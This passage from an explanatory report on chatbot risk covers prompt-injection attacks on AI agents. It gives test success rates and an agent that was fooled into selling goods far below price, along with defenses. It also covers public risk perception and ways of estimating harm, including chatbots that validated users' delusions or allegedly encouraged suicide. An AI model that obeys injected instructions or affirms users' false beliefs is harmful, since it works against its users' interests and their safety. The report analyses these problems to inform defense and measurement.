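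Greater capability helps chatbots resist crude attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that early attacks could give the agent direct orders, and that models became less likely to obey as they got smarter. Attackers responded by trying to deceive the agent, for example by presenting data theft as a routine office procedure. One such attack, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked 50% of the time in testing.

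Researchers have found several of these weaknesses before any known theft. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes one that the security company Radware discovered in ChatGPT's connections to outside apps. Hidden commands could persist, spread, and steal data without a click from the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 2025.

### Success rates in 2026

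OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI system that learns to write attacks. When GPT-Red hid instructions in material that GPT-5.6 Sol was reading, 3.77% of its attempts succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rates for two related models were 3.32% (Terra) and 2.94% (Luna). A month later, OpenAI reported that 0.21% of such attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol.

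Other models in the new generation did not match Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays an October result from OpenAI, which implies that 2.87% of attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded. If the test was the same, attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded about 14 times as often as attacks on Astra.

OpenAI's figures may be too favorable because the company also trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks. Other attackers might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. Successful attacks can do expensive damage. When GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office, Vendy offered a product valued at over $100 for 50 cents and cancelled someone else's order.

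Attacks succeeded much more often in LivePI, a separate test of five models from several companies in May 2026. Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists overall rates from 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests are too different to compare these rates with OpenAI's.

Attack success rates also depended on where the attacker planted the text. For email, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* lists 2% (one success in 50) for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex. For group chats, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists 100% for all five models. With only 15 tests, the true rate could be somewhat lower, but it is unlikely to be below 80%. An average across channels understates the risk to users if attackers can choose to plant text in a group chat.

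### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The table applies this formula to the 1% rate and to OpenAI's results.

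| Model | Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 25% | 95% |
| Invented example | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 2% | 19% |

TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in a test, not break-ins to a product. They don't measure a real user's risk of losing data, because products have further defenses and most incoming email does not come from skilled attackers. But an agent that reads every message gives strangers many more chances to attack than a chatbot that reads one file when its user asks.

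Real attempts are not independent, either. If a text fails because the model recognizes it as a trick, sending it 100 times is little better than sending it once. But attackers can test different texts on their own account until one works, then send that text to everyone. The first attempt on each victim might then succeed far more often than the average attempt.

Attacks on a popular agent could also do a lot of harm in total, even though the risk to each user is small. If a million agents running on Astra read a web page with a planted instruction, a success rate of 0.21% would mean 2,100 successful attacks.

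### What each defense costs

Nobody knows how to make a language model immune to prompt injection, and Rescorla thinks it may be impossible with current designs. OpenAI says filters that look for malicious text usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Engineers therefore also try to limit the damage a misled agent can do. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer's software limits how much any customer can receive. Similarly, a minimum price in Vendy's software would have prevented the 50-cent offer, even if the agent had been completely fooled.

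| Defense | How it limits harm | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An agent can't leak an inbox it can't open | Time to set up, and less help with unexpected problems |
| Confirmations | A payment or message waits for the user's approval | Interruptions, and delays when the user is away |
| Reversible actions | The user can undo a mistake, for example by deleting a draft | Slower results, and sometimes a higher price for a refundable booking |
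| Separating data from instructions | Text in an email can't decide what the agent does next | The agent may also ignore genuine requests in emails |

Narrow permissions conflict with the main attraction of these products. OpenAI recommends giving agents specific instructions instead of broad access and vague directions, according to Fortune. But a dot can't find its user a cheaper television unless it can see what the user has bought and keeps checking prices.

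Meta's Muse agent works in an isolated part of its cloud computer and never receives the user's real passwords. Other models inspect what goes into and out of the main model for signs of an attack. Another program, Sentinel, controls every interaction with the outside world, and the agent can't override it. An attacker who completely fooled Muse would still not get the passwords, though the agent might misuse an account it was already allowed to use.

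Sheasha accepts that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who shows it a successful prompt injection that affects one user, so it evidently thinks such attacks are possible.

Security barriers may not help in a case like Robb's, because giving a buyer an address is a normal part of selling something locally and would not look like an attack. A question showing him the address and the buyer's name would have been more useful. Barriers also can't prevent an attack that affects only the agent's judgment. For example, hidden text on a shopping site could make an agent recommend a poor laptop, and the user might then approve the purchase.

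### Why people stop reading confirmations

Confirmation requests protect only users who read them, and careful reading is rarely worth the time. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day, each request takes ten seconds to read, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The user would see a harmful request about every 50 days and spend about 2.8 hours reading to catch each one. If the typical mistake cost $30 to fix, many people would reasonably stop reading. After hundreds of harmless requests, users also start to tap "approve" out of habit.

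A better agent makes careful reading even less worthwhile. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, a user would have to read for 28 hours to catch one. As with wrong answers, the users who checked most carefully lose the most when they stop.

Even a careful user can approve a harmful request if the agent describes it wrongly. For example, an agent misled by an attacker may present a theft as routine paperwork. Ordinary software can avoid this by showing the exact amount, the recipient and the information to be sent, without relying on the agent's description. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url. When Safe Url detects that the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, ChatGPT either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

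Companies can also ask users for approval less often. TechRepublic recommends requiring approval for payments, password use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. An agent could save drafts and compare prices without asking, because the user can easily correct any mistakes. A seller who has not had to approve 20 trivial requests that day is more likely to read a request to share their address with a stranger.

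## How people judge the risk

Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, regardless of its measured rate of harm. Someone who approves an AI agent's request without reading it has judged the risk to be low, usually without any figures. Psychologists have studied perceived risk since the 1970s, when the public feared nuclear power far more than most experts did.

### Dread, liking and memory

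The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new each one was and how much control people had over it. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards:

- *Dread* is high when people feel they can't control a hazard, when it could kill many at once, or when some people bear the risk while others get the benefit.
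- *Unfamiliarity* is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its effects.

The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier laypeople judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgments followed expected deaths more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts ranked X-rays, a familiar hazard, 7th, while League members ranked them 22nd.

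Some evidence suggests that lack of control also worries chatbot users. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) analyzed users' posts and found that the posts often described AI exceeding its expected limits. One user had repeatedly failed to "reach a human" and feared a future at the mercy of indifferent AI agents. The posts come from people who chose to write about their worries, so they don't show how common such worries are.

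People also tend to judge things they like as both useful and safe, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested it in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). When they told people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits, people often judged it less risky, though they had learned nothing about its risks. The closest evidence for chatbots comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which people trusted flattering models more than critical ones. The experiments did not measure perceived risk.

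People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), a study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed more than ten times as many. Accidents make the news more often than deaths from disease. A widely reported suicide after months of chatbot use could similarly make such deaths seem common, but this is an inference from studies of other dangers.

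### How experts and the public rated 71 scenarios

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, with those of 1,110 members of the German public (1,100 according to the paper's tables). The study used 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, from creating jobs to seeing humans as a threat. Each participant rated a random 15 for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

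| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how each group combined risk and benefit into an overall judgment:

- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit
- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

When judging a scenario's value, the public gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk, and experts gave it about three times as much. If a scenario seemed 10 points riskier, it would need to seem about 5 points more beneficial for the public to value it the same, and about 3 points more for experts.

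These weights are the study's best-known result, but they explain very little of the gap between the public's and the experts' overall value ratings. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' formula gives about −20, the same as the public's actual score. The public was more negative because it expected more risk and less benefit. Better information could therefore narrow the gap, in whichever direction the evidence points.

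People who saw more risk saw less benefit, both among the public (correlation −0.64) and among experts (−0.30). *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) presents this pattern as the affect heuristic, in which people judge risk and benefit by their general feeling about something. The pattern fits that explanation, but someone whose 15 random scenarios included several disasters would also have had good reason to report high risk and low benefit.

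The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. But the experts may not be a reliable standard, because Brauner and colleagues recruited many of them through personal contacts, and only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognized authorities. The data also date from early 2023, and the scenarios concern AI in general, so the results are little help in judging the risk of asking a chatbot about a rash.

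### Worry about society and about one's own chatbot

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 52% in 2023.

Overall concern stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, even though chatbots became far more capable. Concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

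*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive views in all of them, so the result does not depend on Pew's wording. But general questions about AI combine at least three worries: what AI will do to society, what it will do to the respondent in future, and what the respondent's own chatbot is doing now. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey that asked the same 5,119 adults about each.

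| Subject of the question | Negative, or hurts | Positive, or helps |
|---|---|---|
| Society over the next 20 years | 40% | 16% |
| The respondent over the next 20 years | 31% | 23% |
| Own chatbot use: productivity | 5% | 30% |
| Own chatbot use: being informed | 5% | 28% |
| Own chatbot use: creativity | 11% | 21% |
| Own chatbot use: happiness | 5% | 8% |
| Own chatbot use: relationships | 7% | 6% |

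The figures for chatbot use are shares of all adults, about half of whom don't use chatbots. People were most negative about society and least negative about their own productivity and knowledge. None of these questions is about the chance of injury, so even the most personal ones don't measure how dangerous people think their chatbot is.

Other surveys show the same split. King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in April 2026 and found that 41% were afraid of AI, yet 43% expected to use it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Yet a fifth of adults told Pew they get medical advice from chatbots. The two groups may barely overlap, and a person can also reasonably accept a chatbot's suggestions at home but object to a hospital relying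 on one.

Pew's latest results are more negative, but they are also about AI's effects on society. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more Americans now worry that AI is moving too fast. In the October survey behind the report, young adults drove a rise in concern about the environment and education. A student may think that AI will damage schools and still consider a chatbot harmless for checking an essay, so growing fear of AI is weak evidence that people think their own chatbots have become more dangerous.

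### What AI researchers worry about

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analyzed 4,260 responses to what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers. They compared some of the responses with earlier surveys of the UK public. Nine percent of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

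The two groups agreed much more about the harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. As in the German study, much of the disagreement was about benefits. Among the public, 36% thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers.

When asked for their single biggest worry, 10.6% of the researchers named malicious use, 8.8% misinformation and 3.4% existential risk, such as human extinction. A further 4.0% named the related worry of alignment and control, and those who gave other answers may also worry about existential risk. Inaccurate or unreliable performance, the worry closest to a chatbot giving a wrong answer about a rash, also got 4.0%.

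The UCL team surveyed researchers in June and July 2024 and published the results in March 2026, so the results don't include reactions to models released after the survey. The response rate was 7.6%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

### Fearing the strong model and trusting the fluent one

People can overestimate or underestimate the danger of chatbots. Someone who avoids the newest chatbot because it is powerful may be reacting to a catastrophic risk that their choice hardly affects. An older model will usually make more factual errors.

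The opposite mistake is to trust a chatbot because it is fluent and agreeable. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), a Pew survey of August 2026, reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. But people can report only the errors they notice. If chatbots became more convincing without becoming more accurate, this percentage would probably fall, which would look like an improvement in accuracy.

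Self-reports of influence have the same limit. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a US poll, found that 22% of chatbot users said they had felt manipulated, 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 51% admitted being lazy or taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time. Users whom a chatbot has successfully manipulated may not have noticed, so the 22% may not include them.

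Giving people more information does not always make them better at checking an AI's output. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations of an AI's recommendations made people rely on the recommendations more but did not help them tell which ones were correct. In another study, certification labels raised people's trust in a system before they used it and made them less vigilant.

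### An experiment with stronger warnings

Most chatbots carry a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues published an experiment with 500 US adults that tested whether more detailed warnings would work better for health questions:

1. One group of 116 people saw only the short disclaimer. The other 384 first clicked through a series of cards, each describing a risk, showing a bad answer and explaining what was wrong with it.
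2. Some of these people got risks specific to health, and some also got an explanation of how language models produce such errors.
3. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT and rated their trust in chatbots for health information.
4. They also rated how confident they were in deciding when to use one.

| Average rating out of 5 | Short disclaimer | Detailed warnings |
|---|---|---|
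| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The detailed warnings clearly lowered trust, and health-specific warnings lowered it further. Confidence fell slightly instead of rising as the researchers had predicted, but the fall could be due to chance. Many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

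After reading the warnings, people leaned more toward web search for medical questions and for help managing a condition. For companionship, they preferred the chatbot whatever they had read, although the studies of heavy use and delusional spirals suggest that this use also carries risks.

Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and felt surest about when to use it. The detailed warnings brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people and made the better-informed people more confident. However, Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with only two quiz questions, so this result needs to be replicated with a better test.

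Confidence is also a doubtful measure of success. The experiment did not measure whether anyone checked an answer or made a better decision. Lower confidence would be an improvement for someone who had been sure of a wrong answer, but it could also do harm. In Bean and colleagues' medical trial, participants dropped many correct suggestions, and a general warning might have led them to drop more. A warning about which answers to check, and where to check them, would be more useful than one that made people suspicious of every answer.

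### What a rate of injury leaves out

Public fear can differ from measured harm without being mistaken. Slovic argued that ordinary people sometimes lack facts about a hazard, but that their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts' calculations omit. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly define risks as possible threats to anything people value, and they reject the old explanation that the public mistrusts technology out of ignorance. Brauner and colleagues cite a supporting study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT perceived greater risks from AI.

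Four of these concerns apply to chatbots:

- *Consent.* An adult who asks a chatbot about a rash has chosen the risk. A patient whose insurer uses AI to decide claims has not, and of the healthcare uses in Pew's survey, this was the one the fewest Americans were open to.
- *Fairness.* The same average rate of harm is worse if most users save time while a few people with psychosis bear nearly all the injuries.
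- *Control.* Eight in ten US adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. People may value being able to stop a system or reach a human even if this prevents few injuries.
- *Uncertainty.* A measured rate may be wrong. Researchers could not agree on how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and a new model has no record at all. Caution is reasonable when the company that reports a low rate also profits from it.

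People may also want less risk than companies offer. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. That standard is hard to apply to chatbots because even a very low risk can add up to many deaths when so many people use them. If each of the 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems faced that risk once a week, about 1,200 would die in a year, compared with about 150 people a year in aviation.

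The defense of public judgment also has limits, because consent and fairness affect whether a risk is acceptable and who should decide about it, but not how likely an answer is to hurt someone. A parent whose child's school requires a chatbot without asking has grounds to complain, whatever its injury rate. But when the same parent chooses between two chatbots for homework at home, it matters a great deal which one harms fewer children.

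## How to estimate the actual risk

A parent choosing the safer of two chatbots would need to know how often each one injures the people who use it. No company publishes that rate, so anyone who wants it has to estimate it from company figures, news reports, court cases, medical records and tests. Five questions help to turn this material into an estimate, or show why it can't support one:

1. What counts as harm?
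2. How many cases did somebody find?
3. How many people used the chatbot over the same period?
4. What is the base rate, meaning how often the same thing happens to similar people regardless of chatbot use?
5. What is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot?

The order of these steps matters because researchers have to define cases before they can count them, and they need the count before they can divide by the number of users to get a rate. Comparing that rate with a base rate doesn't show whether a particular person would have had a breakdown without the chatbot. If breakdowns are equally common among chatbot users and similar people who don't use chatbots, the chatbot may have had no effect, or it may have caused 1,000 breakdowns and prevented 1,000 others.

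### OpenAI's count of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The resulting numbers of people in the first two rows of the table come from the Australian Psychological Society.

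| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one sign, so the three rows together cover somewhere between 1.2 million and about 3 million people.

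Definitions like these tend to become less precise when others repeat them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes the 0.15% as users with signs of severe distress, including suicidal thoughts and delusion, although OpenAI counted signs of psychosis and mania separately.

The estimates also depend on automated classifiers, whose false alarms can inflate the count. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users really discussed suicidal plans in a week. A classifier that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else would flag 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 wrongly. The total would be about 1.2 million, 50% more than the true number. OpenAI may correct for such errors, but it warns that small differences in method can change the results significantly. Diel and colleagues point out that no outsider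 has verified the figures.

A weekly figure doesn't convert directly into a yearly one either. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but 62 million if they were different people each week.

### Why distress is not the same as harm

OpenAI counted people in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT had hurt them. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan to die may have had the plan for months, and they are included in the 1.2 million whether the reply made things worse or persuaded them to call a friend. The figure is an estimate of one factor in the formula for expected harm, the share of users in a risky situation.

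That share can even rise because a product has improved. If people began to confide suicidal thoughts that they used to hide from everyone, OpenAI would count more of these users, though nobody would be worse off. The share also leaves out many people who do come to harm, such as a patient who stays at home because a chatbot gave bad medical advice.

The next factor is the chance of a bad response. OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and automated graders found that 91% of its replies met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. That figure appears to come from this test, but OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A reply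 can also fall short of the standards for reasons other than leaving out a hotline. Multiplying 1.2 million people by 9% to get 108,000 failures a week would therefore produce a worthless estimate.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated its estimates of distress since. By October 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 1.8 million people, a 50% increase due entirely to growth in users. The share may well have changed, though, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable.

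The newer company figures measure exposure. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and under 2% of them use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). We can learn little from an average about the few heavy users, who matter most if long conversations are riskier. If 10 million teenagers used ChatGPT, 2% would be 200,000.

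OpenAI also reported that after a reminder to take a break, nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The company took this as a sign that the reminders work, but the figure means little without knowing how many teenagers would have paused or stopped in that time anyway. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random sample.

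### How many deaths to expect anyway

Suicide is one harm with a well-known base rate. The world's rate was 8.9 deaths per 100,000 people in 2021, the latest year with data from the World Health Organization (WHO), according to UN News (2025). If ChatGPT had no effect at all and its users died by suicide at that rate, the number of deaths among 800 million users would be:

800,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = 71,200 a year, or about 1,370 a week

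For 1.2 billion users, it would be 106,800 a year, or about 2,050 a week.

These numbers are rough. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) explains that the rate of 8.9 per 100,000 is adjusted to a standard mix of ages, which ChatGPT's users don't share. Men also die by suicide at more than twice the rate of women, so the estimate depends on the share of users who are men. At the African rate of 11.5 per 100,000, the 71,200 would become 92,000. The base rate is also partly estimated, because WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* relies on statistical models for 97 of 183 countries, accounting for about 61% of suicides, where death records are too poor.

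About 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. If 71,200 suicides a year would occur among ChatGPT's weekly users even if ChatGPT had no effect, then roughly one in ten people who died would have been a user by coincidence alone. Finding ChatGPT on a dead person's phone is therefore no evidence that it contributed, though what it wrote to them might be.

However, this calculation can't rule out that ChatGPT causes some suicides. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause 712 additional deaths a year, which would be terrible. But an effect of that size, whether harmful or beneficial, would be almost impossible to see in national statistics. The global rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000 people between 2019 and 2021, and the same change among 800 million people amounts to 800 deaths a year.

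Choosing the wrong comparison group could also make ChatGPT seem responsible for deaths it didn't cause. At the average suicide rate, about 107 of the 1.2 million users who showed signs of suicidal planning in one week would die by suicide in the following year. The true number is surely much higher, because people with suicidal plans are in far more danger than the average person. The fair comparison is with people who have similar plans but don't discuss them with a chatbot. They are hard to find because many tell no one.

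Deaths are only part of the harm. WHO says there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult who dies, which would mean over 27,000 attempts a week among 800 million people.

### Incident databases

AI incident databases collect cases from the news. They help identify new kinds of harm, because a single report can reveal a failure that no tester had thought of. But they are a poor way to measure how often harm occurs.

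The first difficulty is defining harm. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a database of AI incidents and hazards. An April entry, *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), describes a test in which researchers from New York and London ran five chatbots through simulated cases of psychosis. According to the entry, Grok's use "has directly led to harm", but the test involved no patients, so under the OECD's definitions it was a hazard, not an incident. Anyone estimating harm by counting entries would have included a case in which no one was injured.

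The number of entries also depends on press attention. Imagine that chatbots harm 10,000 people in each of two years. In the first year, few journalists know about the problem, and they report one case in 1,000. In the second, after a famous lawsuit, they report one in 200. A database would record 10 cases and then 50, and a reader might conclude that the newer chatbots were five times as dangerous. Companies release more capable models every year, so greater capability would seem to have caused the apparent rise in harm.

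Journalists don't choose cases at random. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarizes a 2026 review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. Teenagers may be more vulnerable, or newspapers may be more likely to cover a teenager's death than a middle-aged man's. ChatGPT and Character.AI came up most often, but ChatGPT has so many more users than its rivals that it would come up often even if it were safer.

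### Lawsuits and case reports

Lawsuits provide much more detail but cover far fewer people. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. ABC7 News describes *Raine v. OpenAI* as the first lawsuit to accuse the company of wrongful death.

A case like this can reveal records that researchers rarely see, such as months of messages and a company's internal decisions about safety, and these can show step by step how a failure happened. The two sides disagree about what caused Raine's death. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in its answer to the suit that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about the messages they cite, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline a hundred times and still encourage suicide at other times. The court only has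 to decide whether OpenAI is liable for one death, so a verdict for either side would leave the rate of harm among users as uncertain as before.

Even when the facts of a case aren't in dispute, it can be unclear what would have happened without the chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Without ChatGPT, she might have told one of them and received help, or she might have told nobody. The transcripts can't show which, and the answer largely determines whether ChatGPT's existence made her situation worse.

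Doctors face the same problem with patients they have examined in person. The psychiatric case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose delusions a chatbot had validated. The doctors saw the chatbot as one of several factors that affected the patient's behavior, treatment and decline, but not as the primary cause. A yes-or-no count of "chatbot cases" can't represent this patient accurately, because including the case suggests that the chatbot caused the psychosis and excluding it suggests that the chatbot had no effect.

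The fact that heavy chatbot use came before an episode is also weak evidence that it caused the episode. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the reports of "AI-associated psychosis" can suggest how chatbots might worsen delusions but can't establish that they do. Mania often brings sleeplessness and a flood of ideas, and someone who wants to share those ideas at 4 a.m. will find few people to talk to. Heavy chatbot use could therefore be an early symptom of an episode that would have happened anyway, which is another form of reverse causation.

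### A week of conversations with Claude

Companies can avoid the bias of news reports by taking a random sample of all conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?* with about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as false beliefs about reality, value judgments that aren't really the person's own, or actions that conflict with the person's values. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations:

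1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical work.
2. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, from "none" to "severe".
3. When the rating was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

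| Distortion of the user's... | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgments | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

In a typical severe case, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were being stalked or were a prophet. Users usually already held these beliefs and asked for confirmation, so Claude agreed with falsehoods more often than it invented them.

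The same rate can sound small or large depending on the units. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. Neither number is a rate per person, since 76 such conversations in 100,000 could involve 76 people or just one.

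The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly asks about their marriage. The average would also fall if more programmers used Claude, even if Claude treated everyone as before.

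The rates of actual distortion are the closest any company has come to counting harm in a random sample of conversations. The researchers think these rates are probably a lower bound, because users who come to regret Claude's advice seldom return to tell Claude. But classification errors could also make the measured rates too high. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error could still mean rating a "moderate" case as "severe". If 1% of conversations were moderate and 0.05% severe, misclassifying just 3% of the moderate ones as severe would raise the severe rate to about 0.08%.

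The study also has no comparison group. Friends and internet forums confirm people's suspicions too, and the transcripts can't show whether users would have held the same beliefs without Claude.

### A rising trend with several explanations

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common from late 2024 to late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. This trend seems to support the fear that more capable AI puts users in more danger.

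The data behind this trend are different from the 1.5 million conversations and include only chats that users submitted with feedback, such as a thumbs-up. The people who submit feedback may change over time. Suppose at least moderate potential appears in 5% of personal chats and 1% of technical ones, and neither rate changes. If the personal share of the feedback grows from 20% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 1.8% to 2.6%. People may also have come to trust AI with more personal decisions. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any model.

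Giving both generations of Claude the same conversations would separate the explanations. If the newer models did no worse, the rise would have to come from the users or from how they used Claude. That result still wouldn't show that the rise is harmless, because people might be asking Claude about their marriages because it is more capable.

Users gave disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a bad guide to harm, just as they were to GPT-4o's flattery.

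### When a test finds no failures

Controlled tests solve some of these problems, because researchers decide what counts as a failure and know how many conversations they ran. But if a developer runs 300 conversations and finds no dangerous replies, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, so it would be a mistake to report it as zero.

If a model fails in 1% of conversations, the chance of 300 in a row without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 conversations without a failure, 1% is about the highest failure rate that is still plausible by the usual standard of 95% confidence. More generally, after *n* conversations without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

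The table applies the rule to crisis conversations. The last column assumes that 1.2 million people have one such conversation each in a week.

| Conversations without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Dangerous replies in a week |
|---|---|---|
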